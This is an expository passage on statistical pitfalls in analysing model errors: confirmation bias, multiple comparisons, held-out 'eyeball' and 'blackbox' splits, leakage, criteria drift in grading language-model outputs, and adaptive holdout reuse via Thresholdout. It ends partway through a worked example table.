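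Land birds usually appear on land in the study's bird photographs. The models classified more than 99% of those correctly, but only 81% to 83% of land birds on water. The water background is a well-known weakness, but the models still classified most land birds on water correctly, so something else must also affect which ones they get wrong. The method suggests a plausible extra cause in one cluster of errors, where the model wrongly classified the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. But the cluster contains only errors, so it doesn't show how often the model gets a bird's size wrong and still gives the right answer.

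Clustering only errors also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. In one version of the test, land birds on water made up 4% of the photographs but about a quarter of the errors, so they were much easier to find among the errors. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this is why their method recovered known weaknesses better than Domino. They report no user study, and their only check on the previously unknown weaknesses the method found was to examine examples.

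## How analysts come to believe false patterns

In the object-detection study, only about half of the hypotheses people wrote after seeing a model's errors were correct. Other researchers have studied how people come to believe in patterns that do not exist, under more controlled conditions. Their participants solved number puzzles or read charts rather than diagnosing models, so applying the results to error analysis takes some inference.

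Such beliefs can come from looking many times at noisy data or from confirmation bias, and the two faults call for different remedies.

### Testing the examples that should fit

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes the 2-4-6 task, a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason published in the 1960s. The experimenter tells participants that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 follow a rule and asks them to find it. They propose other sequences, such as 3-5-7, and learn whether each one follows the rule. The rule is only that the numbers must ascend, yet people find it hard to discover. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" tends to try more sequences of that kind, hears "yes" every time and grows more confident. Trying 1-2-9 would have shown that the rule was broader.

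Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, meaning that a person tests an idea on cases that should fit it. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that the strategy is often sensible, even though it can look like a refusal to seek contrary evidence. The answer to 3-5-7 could have been "no", which would have forced the participant to drop the idea. Whether such a test can expose a mistake depends on how the suspected rule relates to the true one.

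Suppose a model that sorts a bank's messages fails whenever the true cause is present, and never otherwise. An analyst who suspects the wrong cause would see the following.

| Suspected cause | True cause | Messages that fit the suspicion | Messages that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in messages about fees | Any negation | All wrong, so the idea looks right | Some wrong, so the idea is too narrow |
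| Any negation | Negation in messages about fees | Some right, so the idea is too broad | All right, so the idea looks right |

Wason's task resembles the top row, where positive tests can never reveal the mistake. In the bottom row, only positive tests can reveal it.

The suspected and true causes often overlap only partly, so exceptions can turn up both among examples that fit the hypothesis and among those that do not. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests, which check examples that fit, find exceptions faster if the thing to be explained is uncommon and the hypothesis covers about as many cases. Suppose the model gets 200 of 1,000 messages wrong, and the analyst's rule matches 200 messages, of which the model got 100 wrong. A message that fits the rule has a 50% chance of being an exception, because the model got half of them right. A message that does not fit has a 12.5% chance,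 because the model got 100 of those 800 wrong. Errors are usually the minority, so it makes sense to start with examples that fit.

The problem in error analysis arises when the analyst narrows the search further, to only the *failures* that fit the idea. In this example, that search would return 100 messages that seem to support the idea and none of the 100 that count against it. A positive test has to include cases whose outcome the analyst does not yet know.

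### Protecting a favourite idea

An analyst who does look at successes can still hold on to a suspicion by revising it. Suppose questions of more than 20 words are no harder for the model than others. The analyst may decide that the real problem is long questions about loans, or that "long" should have meant 30 words. Either could be true. But if length is irrelevant and the analyst tests the rule separately on five topics, there is a 23% chance that at least one topic will show a statistically significant effect at the 5% level.

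Stopping at the first success has a similar effect. An analyst might check messages in batches, test all the data so far after each batch, and stop as soon as the difference is significant. With up to five equal batches, an irrelevant feature has about a 14% chance of passing the test instead of 5%.

An analyst can be misled even by a single test. Suppose someone notices several long questions among the errors and tests only whether length matters. Had the errors looked different, the same person would have tested something else. The p-value assumes that the analyst would have run this test whatever the data looked like, so it overstates the evidence. In *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, Pu and Kay (2018) apply the title phrase, which comes from the statisticians Gelman and Loken, to the wider problem of "unaddressed flexibility in data analysis that leads to unreliable conclusions".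 Pu and Kay think that this is usually neither malicious nor the analyst's fault, since few tools distinguish between exploring data and confirming a finding.

In these examples, bias gives the preferred idea extra chances to succeed. Bias can also mislead an analyst who has one rule, one test and ample data. Suppose 5% of the model's answers are borderline for both long and short questions. An analyst who suspects that long questions cause errors might count the borderline answers as errors for long questions but accept them for short ones. This would create a false gap of five percentage points between the two error rates. Collecting more messages wouldn't remove the gap, and would make it look more certain, because the analyst would judge the new messages the same way.

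### What people found in generated data

The effect of making many comparisons is easier to measure, because researchers can generate data in which they know which patterns are real. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues had 28 people explore such data with a charting tool and write down any observations they considered reliable. Over 60% of these observations were false.

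*Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) describes the data, which resembled records from a shopping website or a sleep study, with 300 or 1,000 rows and 10 or 12 columns for things such as age, income and hours of sleep. For each participant, a program paired the columns at random and gave each pair a correlation of random strength. Columns from different pairs were unrelated. The program therefore determined whether a claim, such as that older people sleep less, was true or false.

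Pu and Kay report that, on average, 37.5% of a participant's observations were correct and the false discovery rate was 73.8%. The false discovery rate covers only claims that a pattern exists, not claims that two columns are unrelated.

Both figures depend heavily on how few true relationships there were. Ten columns form 45 pairs, and only five pairs were truly related, so someone who claimed relationships at random would have been wrong 89% of the time. The share of true ones could be much higher among an analyst's suspicions about a model, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often those suspicions are wrong.

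The comparison between ways of checking the observations is more useful. Zgraggen introduces it with an invented charity that sends its new donors a different gift each year. An analyst compares ten years, sees unusually many repeat donors in the year of the USB drive, and concludes that people liked the gift. The data are random. Three colleagues then check the claim:

- One tests it on the same data and gets a p-value of 0.028, which seems to confirm it.
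- Another waits for new data, and the effect does not appear.
- The last returns to the original data but corrects for all ten comparisons, and gets 0.306.

The researchers applied the same three checks to the participants' real observations. Garg and Wang (2022) give the resulting false discovery rates in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of lecture slides on the study.

| Check | False discovery rate |
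|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Test on the same data | 11% |
| Test on new data | 4.6% |
| Test on the same data, corrected for every comparison | 6% |

Correcting for every comparison worked about as well as new data, but it required a record of everything each person had looked at. The researchers used recordings, eye tracking and interviews to reconstruct about 22 unreported comparisons per participant, on top of the five or six each reported. Few teams will have such a record of their own error analysis, so new data are usually more practical.

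Looking at many charts explains only part of the problem. Suppose participants claimed 100 patterns, of which 74 were false. Even if all 26 true patterns passed the test on the same data, no more than about three false ones could have passed if the false discovery rate fell to 11%. This is approximate, since the published rates may be averages over people. So most of the false patterns were apparently not significant even in the data where participants had seen them. Participants seem to have believed them because they underestimated how much a single chart can vary by chance.

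According to the slides, neither a background in statistics nor experience with charts correlated significantly with accuracy. With 28 participants, however, only a correlation stronger than about 0.37 would have counted as significant.

### Narrower questions and clearer charts

Another study found far fewer mistakes. In *Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2019), Battle and Heer asked 27 users of Tableau, a charting program, to answer questions about three datasets. About 20% of the answers were wrong, according to *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024). Battle and Heer suspected that their participants did better because they were more skilled and had more focused tasks.

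The type of question may matter too. One question was which of four aircraft parts appeared to get damaged the most. It concerns only the records themselves, so anyone who reads the chart correctly will get it right. The participants who explored generated data had to judge whether a pattern would hold beyond the rows they saw. Error analysis involves both kinds of question. Finding which topic has the most errors in a test set takes only a careful count, but deciding whether the model is worse at that topic also requires allowing for chance.

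Sarma and colleagues also argue that nobody can call a 60% error rate excessive without knowing how bad the mistakes are. Participants might reasonably have reported every possible pattern if they thought that missing a real one was worse than reporting a false one. Sarma and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with explicit payoffs. Its 180 participants saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time, each showing the profits of 20 of a region's 200 stores, and decided which regions were profitable on average, when about 70% were not.

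| Decision | Region is profitable | Region is not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as profitable | Win 50 points | Lose 150 points |
| Mark as not profitable | Lose 40 points | Win 10 points |

The researchers chose these amounts to encourage people to keep their false discovery rate at or below 25%. One group saw a dot for each store, another saw the average with a 50% confidence interval, and the third saw a curve showing which values of the true average were most plausible. For comparison, a program that tested every region without correcting for the number of regions had a false discovery rate of about 45%.

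People who saw only the dots did worse than the program. Many of them said they had counted the dots above and below zero, which ignores how large each profit or loss is. The rate was 39% with intervals and 34% with curves, better than the program's but still well above the target. But people who used these clearer displays also missed more of the profitable regions.

Sarma and colleagues take the lower rates as a sign that people partly allowed for the number of charts, but general caution seems a simpler explanation. A proper correction becomes stricter as the number of tests grows, yet participants wrongly marked about the same proportion of charts whether they saw 12 or 20. Only two of the 180 participants described a strategy that considered the whole set of charts from the start. More often, people became cautious after losing points.

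The study gives a good reason to display the uncertainty in a slice's error rate, because an analyst who sees only a list of the model's right and wrong answers is in much the same position as the people who counted dots. It does not show whether incentives improve decisions, since everyone had the same payoffs.

### Stating an expectation before looking

Analysts can also write down what they expect before they see the data. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this on 80 crowdworkers, who each answered 16 questions, such as how programmers' incomes relate to their free time. Half of the participants drew the trend they expected before seeing each scatterplot. After seeing it, all participants described what they thought the true relationship was. The researchers had generated each plot from a known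 relationship. Fourteen of the 16 plots had only nine points, and six of those were misleading.

| | Drew their expectation first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 54% | 44.5% |
| False discovery rate | 47.2% | 53.5% |

Drawing a line helped and took almost no extra time overall, but nearly half of the relationships these participants reported still did not exist.

The benefit also might not carry over to error analysis, because Koonchanok and colleagues had set the true relationships to match what 40 other people expected. Drawing a line reminded participants of a belief that was probably right, and they could do well by sticking to it. An analyst's first idea about a model may be wrong, as several experts' belief about similar names was in the BiDAF study, and reminding the analyst of a wrong idea could do harm.

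Some of the results fit this worry. The researchers expected drawing a line to help most with misleading plots, but they found no evidence that it did. Participants who had drawn a line were also less willing to trust the plots with 40 points, which were never misleading. One of them said, "I think that the sample is wrong in some sense," when a large sample contradicted the prediction.

A second experiment, with 120 people, tested two ways to counter this. Everyone first drew a line showing what they expected. One group then saw the points far from their line in red, another saw a band showing the range in which new points would probably fall, and a third saw a plain plot. Neither addition significantly improved accuracy, and the false discovery rate was between 44.6% and 46.7% in all three groups. This is discouraging for the idea of showing people exceptions, but the experiment did not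 directly test what Johnson and colleagues proposed. The red points were already visible on the chart, whereas their tool would fetch photographs that the user had never seen.

People often give too little weight to sample size. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for predicting a film's rating, one right 80% of the time and the other 90%. The second looks better, but only a tenth as many films support it. They recommend showing counts, such as "80 out of 100", because psychology research has found that people make fewer errors of judgement with counts than with percentages. An error report could easily show counts for each slice.

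Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, discuss a broader objection to written predictions. Preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, does not ensure that a test represents the theory well. Critics also see no good reason to think that it makes researchers reflect more deeply. The BiDAF query misrepresented the idea it was meant to test by counting a second mention of the correct name as a distractor, and recording the query in advance would not have fixed this.

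Hullman and Gelman also doubt that anyone can completely separate exploration from confirmation. Whether a chart looks surprising depends on what the viewer expected, so even casual browsing involves comparing the data with a model in the viewer's head. They want tools to help users make that model explicit. For the bank's messages, that could mean working out beforehand what share of the errors would contain a question mark if punctuation made no difference.

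### Matching the remedy to the fault

Most remedies work mainly against one of the two faults. The table is a rough guide, based partly on the experiments and partly on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Against many looks at noise | Against confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on new data | Strong | Weak if the analyst can still change the rule or judge borderline cases freely |
| Correcting for every comparison | Strong if the record is complete | None |
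| Pulling estimates from small slices towards the average | Moderate | None |
| Writing down the rule and the prediction | Prevents later changes, but not a lucky first choice | Moderate, with some risk of strengthening the first idea |
| Searching for counter-examples | Weak, because the same data may contain few | Probably useful |
| Asking a second analyst | Weak if both look at the same data | Probably useful if the second has not heard the first one's idea |

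New data provide weaker evidence if the analyst uses them repeatedly. *VizRec* (2018), a paper on a framework for tools that recommend charts, warns that a held-out set also needs a correction for multiple comparisons unless the user runs only one test on it.

Pulling estimates towards the average is a form of regularization. Pu and Kay recommend it for analysts who want good estimates more than yes-or-no verdicts, and knew of no visual analysis tool that used it. A simple version treats every slice as though it had 40 extra examples with the overall error rate. If that rate is 20%, 8 of the extra examples count as errors. A slice with 10 errors in 20 examples then gets an estimate of 18 in 60, or 30%, instead of 50%. A slice with 100 errors in 200 examples gets 108 in 240, or 45%. The small slice no longer looks as bad as the large one, so the analyst is less likely to pursue it only because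 of a few unlucky examples. But the calculation doesn't correct the error counts if the analyst has judged borderline answers unfairly.

The simplest intervention for confirmation bias is to tell people to look for evidence on both sides. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which such instructions reduced the share of participants who reasoned one-sidedly from 50% to 27.5%. However, considering both sides does not guarantee the right conclusion. An instruction for error analysis should probably be more specific, such as "Find ten messages that fit your rule and that the model got right." If the analyst finds them easily, the next step is to compare error rates.

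Kliegr and colleagues also suggest group decisions, personal accountability and planned pauses, which they take from research on reducing bias in medicine. A second analyst can read the errors and propose a cause without knowing what the first analyst suspects. A second analyst can also grade the model's answers without knowing which slice each came from, which would prevent the false five-point gap in the example of borderline answers. Johnson and colleagues took a similar precaution when they selected photographs.

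A second opinion still can't replace new data. In the charity example, a colleague who looked at the same ten charts would also have noticed the year of the USB drive.

Kliegr and colleagues caution that their review applies findings from psychology to machine learning, and they call for experiments specific to that field. The studies of model errors described earlier only partly meet that need, because the Errudite study had no control group and the VLSlice study did not check whether users' conclusions were true. Researchers could fill both gaps by planting weaknesses in a model, as Plumb and colleagues did to test their software, and randomly assigning analysts who study the model to write predictions, search for counter-examples or work as usual. They could then count how many of the reported causes are real.

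## A development set of which people read only one part

New data protect best against chance patterns, but few teams can collect and label new examples for every suspected cause. A team can instead leave some of its existing data unread. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft book of practical advice, Andrew Ng (2018) recommends doing this with the development set, the data on which a team compares versions of its model. The team randomly splits the set into an "Eyeball" set, which people read, and a "Blackbox" set, for which they see only scores.

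In his example, a model gets 20% of 5,000 images wrong. Reading all 1,000 errors would take too long, so the team decides to read about 100. It therefore puts a random 500 images in the inspected set and uses the other 4,500 to compare models and tune settings automatically. The team doesn't base any decisions on the separate test set.

The 500 are a sample of all the images, so they include about 400 that the model got right. Ng's instructions for error analysis use only the errors, but anyone who suspects a cause can immediately check the 400 for exceptions, where the suspected cause is present but the model was still right.

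### How many errors to read

For tasks that people do well, Ng considers 10 errors very few. He says about 20 give a rough sense of the main sources of error, 50 a good sense and 100 a very good one. Simple calculations support these estimates.

| Errors read | Chance of missing a cause behind 5% of errors | 95% interval for a cause's share if it explains a fifth of the errors read |
|---|---|---|
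| 10 | 60% | 6% to 51% |
| 20 | 36% | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 8% | 11% to 33% |
| 100 | under 1% | 13% to 29% |

A better model needs a larger inspected set. If it gets only 5% of examples wrong, people have to read about 2,000 to find 100 errors. For the uninspected set, Ng suggests 1,000 to 10,000 examples, though even 100 would be useful.

If a team has too few examples for both sets, Ng would have people read them all, because he considers reading more important. That is reasonable for finding ideas, but it leaves no unread examples to test them on.

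### How reading leads to overfitting

The model never trains on the development set, but the people improving it learn from the part they read. Suppose a bank's model sorts a message about a card stuck in a cash machine under "withdrawals" when it belongs under "lost cards". Someone reads the message and adds a line about stuck cards to the model's instructions, which fixes the error on that message and perhaps one or two others. After 50 such additions, the model may do much better on the messages people read but hardly any better on new ones. Rules can overfit in the same way if an analyst adjusts them to exclude a few successes they remember.

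Choosing between finished prompts (the written instructions to a language model) can also cause overfitting, because the best score, like the worst slice in a search, is partly luck. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn of this in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. In their running example, a language model rates how specific students' study goals are. On ten conversations, its agreement with expert ratings was 0.222, where 1 is perfect. After they revised the prompt, it reached 0.894. Some of this improvement is probably real, because in all seven original disagreements the model's rating was one point too high. But because those ten conversations guided the revision, they cannot show how well the prompt works on others.

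A single score reveals little about any one example, so people overfit the uninspected set much more slowly. The set can also expose fixes that cause errors elsewhere. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the prompt of a small model that had to answer from documents and cite them. The model then passed 9 of 30 test cases, down from 26. Someone who reran only the few errors that prompted such a change could easily miss this drop.

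### When the two scores drift apart

Ng's warning sign is a score that rises much faster on the inspected set than on the uninspected one. The team should then replace the inspected set, either with newly labelled data or with examples from the uninspected set. Taking examples from the uninspected set shrinks it, so three such replacements would reduce Ng's 4,500 unread examples to 3,000. The team can still use the old inspected examples to check that past errors do not return.

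Small differences between the scores mean little. If the true error rate is 20% in both sets, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/500 + 1/4,500)) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. A difference has to exceed about 3.7 points to fall outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500, and even an unlimited uninspected set would only reduce the margin to 3.5 points.

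Comparing how much each score has *improved* is usually more sensitive, because it removes any difference that existed at the start. If a new version changes whether the model is right on 10% of examples, the margin for the difference between the two improvements is about 2.9 points, compared with about 1.8 points if it changes only 4%.

Correcting ten remembered errors adds two points to the score on 500 examples. That gain could easily go unnoticed if the same change also alters many other answers. Similar scores on the read and unread parts are therefore weak evidence that nobody has overfitted, especially after only one or two changes.

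### Testing the suspicion itself

Ng designed the split to detect overfitted fixes. The split tests a suspected cause only if someone also applies the rule for that cause to the uninspected set. Suppose an analyst reads 500 of the bank's messages, suspects that the model struggles with questions longer than 20 words, and has a computer apply this rule to another 4,500 messages.

| Set | Long questions | Wrong | Other messages | Wrong |
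|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 100 | 28 (28%) | 400 | 72 (18%) |
| Uninspected | 900 | 190 (21.1%) | 3,600 | 710 (19.7%) |

The difference is ten points in the inspected set but only 1.4 points in the uninspected set, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +4.4. Overall accuracy is exactly 80% in both sets, so Ng's warning sign would not appear. The analyst can find the mistake without reading any of the 4,500 uninspected messages, but must not adjust the 20-word limit after seeing the result.

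A successful fix doesn't confirm the suspicion either. Suppose the team tells the model to summarise each message before sorting it, and accuracy rises by three points in both sets. If short messages improve as much as long ones, length was probably not the problem.

### When the same material is in both sets

A random split may put copies of one message in both sets. If 40 customers send the same template complaint, a fix for the copy that someone reads will also correct the copies in the uninspected set. Both scores will rise, although the fix may do nothing for other messages. An idea based on one unusual customer can also wrongly seem confirmed if that customer's other messages are in the uninspected set.

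Researchers have measured this problem mostly between training and test data, where it is common. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) finds that the test data are not independent of the training data in 41 of the 128 time-series datasets in the UCR archive. In 17, some test series are exact copies of training series. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports that the problem overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points for models that learned from the words in purchase records.

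The usual remedy is to keep each group within a single set. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends splitting by a natural unit, such as a company or a code repository, and computing each unit's set from its name, so that adding data later does not move existing units between sets. For the bank, the unit could be the customer. Photographs may need a similarity measure instead. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) groups pictures of discarded hardware by a 64-bit code computed from each image, and counts a picture as a near-duplicate if its code differs from the group's central picture's code in at most six bits. With a random split, 75% of the test pictures would have had a near-duplicate in the training data.

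Complete separation may be impossible. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) describes tests of an agent that converts database code. In those tests, 72% of the test items shared a correct answer with a training item. A new split removed that overlap, but items from the same family of documentation still appeared on both sides. Grouping items by both answer and family would have put 96% of the data in a single group. In such cases, a team can at least report what the sets still share.

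Grouped messages also contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If each customer sent five messages, and results for the same customer had a correlation of 0.3, the 4,500 messages would contain about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. The 3.7-point margin would grow to about 5.5.

### Read, check, then test once

Fang and colleagues divide labelled data into three parts: 10–20% for exploring prompts, 40–60% for choosing between them and 20–30% for a final evaluation. The same division works for testing suspected causes, as long as people write certain things down before opening each part.

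| Part | What people do with it | What to record beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read examples, form suspicions, write rules and try fixes | The method of splitting, the current definition of an error, and any causes people already suspect |
| Check | Run the frozen rules and compare finished versions, seeing only totals | Each rule and its comparison group, the smallest gap that matters, the number of rules, and the result that would end each idea |
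| Final test | Measure the chosen version once | The version, the measure, the target and the decision that depends on the result |

If a rule fails the check and the result leads the analyst to a better one, the analyst has to return to the first part, then test the new rule on unused data or against a stricter threshold. Counterfactual tests also need some extra data, because someone should read the edited inputs. The team can move a random batch out of the second part for this and treat it as read from then on.

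Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, show why researchers should record the smallest gap that matters. They had five language models grade texts by written criteria and rewrote the criteria on which the models disagreed most. They split the data by article or conversation, fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting any evaluation scores, and extracted the human ratings for the evaluation data only after sealing the plan. An increase in agreement among the models had to be at least 0.05 to count.

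On news summaries, agreement among the models rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On dialogues, agreement among the models rose by 0.027. The uncorrected 95% interval for that rise excluded zero, so Han and Kim could have reported a second success if they had not used the threshold and corrected for nine tests. They kept the plan in their own version-controlled records, which is weaker protection than an outside registry, but they listed every change to it with a date.

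### Objections to holding data back

In *VizCertify*, De Stefani, Spiegelberg and colleagues raise three objections to using a held-out set. Their paper is about software that recommends charts, but the objections apply equally to error analysis.

One drawback is that the check can delay the analysis, because nobody should treat a pattern as real until it has passed, yet each observation influences what the analyst looks at next. With labelled data and a written rule, however, the check takes seconds. The analyst can also follow a series of provisional ideas to its end and then check each one that the conclusion depends on.

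Splitting the set also reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, by an amount that depends on the split. Suppose a tenth of 5,000 messages fit a rule, and the model gets 25% of those wrong and 20% of the others. A test on all 5,000 would detect the difference roughly 70% of the time. Testing on 4,500 lowers this to about 65%, and testing on half the data lowers it to about 40%. Ng's uneven split therefore loses little power. Someone who got the idea by reading those 5,000 messages couldn't really achieve the 70% anyway, because the usual test is then invalid.

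Their last objection is repeated use, which *VizRec* also warned about. This is the reason to record the number of rules. The harder problem arises when earlier results suggest later rules.

De Stefani and colleagues prefer to use all the data and set a threshold strict enough to account for every chart the software could have recommended. In a survey of 2,644 people, an existing tool's top recommendation was a chart showing that people who preferred cheese-flavoured crisps were more likely to believe in astrology. The stricter threshold rejected that chart. This method works when a program searches a defined set of filters, but a person reading errors has no fixed list of ideas to correct for.

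### Language-model applications in 2025 and 2026

In interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), practitioners described test sets that were often just lists of examples in a shared document. They kept adding cases and revising their prompts in response. Such a list helps ensure that old errors do not return. But if people add cases because the model failed on them, the list greatly overstates error rates and cannot show whether the model does worse on one slice of the data than on the rest.

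Developers follow a more formal procedure for automated graders, which are language models that judge another model's outputs. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. Developers set aside 10–20% as training examples that can go in the grader's prompt, use 40–45% as a development set for revising the prompt, and keep the rest for a final test. If the prompt turns out to be overfitted, they need a new, untouched test set.

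Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures, which takes at least about 135 examples in total. Even then, the estimates are rough. If a grader catches 32 of 40 failures, the 95% interval for the share it catches is about 65% to 90%.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) automated the revision of such a grader at Meta. A language model uses the grader's mistakes on training data to rewrite the grader's prompt. *AutoRefine* then uses validation data to choose which version to keep and test data to measure the result. These procedures use similar names for sets with different roles.

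| Source | Read while revising | Used only to choose | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | "Eyeball" set | "Blackbox" set | Test set |
| Fang and colleagues | "Explore" set | "Select" set | "Evaluate" set |
| hamel.dev | Training and development sets | None | Test set |
| Shahidi and colleagues | Training set, read by a language model | Validation set | Test set |

In the hamel.dev procedure, developers read the grader's mistakes on the development set, so that set counts as inspected even though it is large. Only the final test can then reveal overfitting.

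Data is also harder to keep unread in language-model applications. Ng's images come with correct labels, but a chatbot's answers often have none until someone reads and grades them. Husain and Shankar advise most companies to let one expert set the standard. If that expert also revises the grader's prompt, the revisions come from someone who has read the test examples. To avoid this, a second person could label the test set, or the expert could label it and have a colleague who never sees it revise the prompt.

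People may also change their definition of an error as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require only that most were.

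That change might reflect a better understanding of what users need, or a standard lowered to suit this model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about changes its participants made. Either way, the error rate falls without any improvement in the model. Teams should expect to revise their criteria while reading the first part of the data, then fix them before anyone labels the rest. If the criteria have to change again later, someone needs to regrade the old examples before comparing scores.

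Even a test set that nobody has read can become outdated. Shahidi and colleagues revised a grader that predicts whether engineers will accept an AI agent's code changes. On 17 recent changes, its agreement with the engineers' decisions, corrected for chance, rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 changes from older versions of the agent's workflow, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02, which is no better than guessing. Both samples are very small, but a team that tested only on the older changes would have kept the original grader, which did worse on recent ones.

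## How many questions can one held-out set answer?

An analyst who writes down 20 rules before opening the held-out data can correct for testing all 20. This is harder if the result for the first rule suggests the second, because the choice of rules then depends on the held-out data. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses how far it can mislead and proposes a way to reuse one held-out set many times.

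### Twenty rules written down in advance

A model's error rate on *n* randomly drawn examples differs by chance from its true rate on all such inputs. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a measured rate is off by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). With *k* rules, the chance that at least one rate is off by more than *t* is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for *t* gives

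*t* = √(ln(2*k*/δ) ÷ 2*n*).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* measured rates are therefore within *t* of the true ones. This is the reasoning behind the Bonferroni correction. For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin *t* is 4.3 percentage points for one rule and 5.8 for 20. Extra rules widen the margin only slightly because *k* is inside a logarithm.

However, *n* is the number of examples behind each estimate, so for a slice it is the size of that slice. If each of the 20 rules matches only 50 messages, the margin is 26 points. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it has to hold for every possible error rate. For a single slice of 50 messages with a 20% error rate, it gives a margin of 19 points, while the usual 95% interval is about 11 points either way.

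### When each answer suggests the next question

Now suppose the analyst asks one question at a time, such as whether the error rate on long messages is above 30%, and learns only "yes" or "no" before choosing the next. There is one possible first question. There are two possible second questions, one for each answer, then four possible third questions, and so on up to 2¹⁹ possible twentieth questions. Altogether there are

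1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 2²⁰ − 1,

or about a million. The analyst will ask only 20 of them, but the data determine which 20. If all million estimates are within the margin, the 20 that the analyst happens to reach must be too. Putting 2²⁰ into the formula as *k* gives a margin of about 9.4 points for *n* = 1,000.

The same counting works for other arrangements. The table assumes 20 questions and a 5% risk.

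| What the analyst learns | Possible questions | Margin with 1,000 examples | Margin with 50 | Examples needed for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, but all questions fixed in advance | 20 | 5.8 points | 26 points | 334 |
| Yes or no, stopping at the first yes | 20 | 5.8 | 26 | 334 |
| Yes or no, stopping at the third yes | 1,350 | 7.4 | 33 | 545 |
| Yes or no, without stopping early | about 1 million | 9.4 | 42 | 878 |
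| The exact error rate each time | about 10⁵⁷ with 1,000 examples | 26 | 89 | about 8,800 |

An analyst who stops at the first "yes" needs no more held-out data than one who fixes the questions in advance, because they continue only after a "no" and so can follow only one path. An analyst who sees exact error rates needs far more data, because a rate measured on 1,000 examples can take 1,001 values, and each could lead to a different next question.

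These margins are worst-case guarantees. They hold even if an analyst always picks the most misleading next question, and they come from adding up the error risks of a million estimates as though no two could be wrong at once. Most analysts' results will be much closer to the truth than the margins allow.

### A false pattern built from small accidents

Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a label of +1 or −1. No attribute was related to the label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and reached a minimum size in each. The analyst then combined 500 of them, weighted equally, into a classifier. Its measured accuracy was above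 63% on both the training and holdout data.

By a rough calculation, each of the 500 attributes alone would predict only about 50.6% of the holdout labels correctly. But the analyst had kept just those whose chance correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets, so the small correlations added up when the attributes were combined. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, describe the same mechanism as combining many "weak" hypotheses into one "strong" false one.

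The usual correction would not have helped. If the analyst had fixed all 10,000 attributes and the final classifier in advance, the margin would have been about 2.5 points, far less than the actual error of 13 points. A margin that covers every classifier the 10,000 yes-or-no answers could have led to is valid, but at 59 points it is too wide to be useful.

Someone analyzing errors on the bank's messages might check hundreds of words, keep those that seem to go with errors in both the inspected and uninspected sets, and call a message "risky" if it contains several of them. This rule could look convincing on the uninspected set even if none of the words mattered.

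### Thresholdout, step by step

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which answers questions about the holdout without letting the analyst see it:

1. The analyst submits a question that gives every example a value between 0 and 1. For an error hypothesis, the value could be 1 if a message is long and the model got it wrong, and 0 otherwise.
2. The program calculates the average value on the training set, which the analyst may examine freely, and on the holdout.
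3. It compares the difference between the averages with a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
4. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is above it, the program returns the holdout average with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

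The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. With this noise, changing a single held-out example would hardly change the probability of any answer, so the analyst cannot learn enough about individual examples to fit a rule to them.

In an invented example, the threshold is 2 points, the budget is 5, and the model gets 20% of all messages wrong. After reading the training messages, the analyst suspects two causes of error, message length and foreign currency as a topic. Long messages make up 40% of each set, and messages about foreign currency make up 5%.

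| Question | Training average | Holdout average | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 12% | 8% | 2.3 points | 8.2% | 4 |
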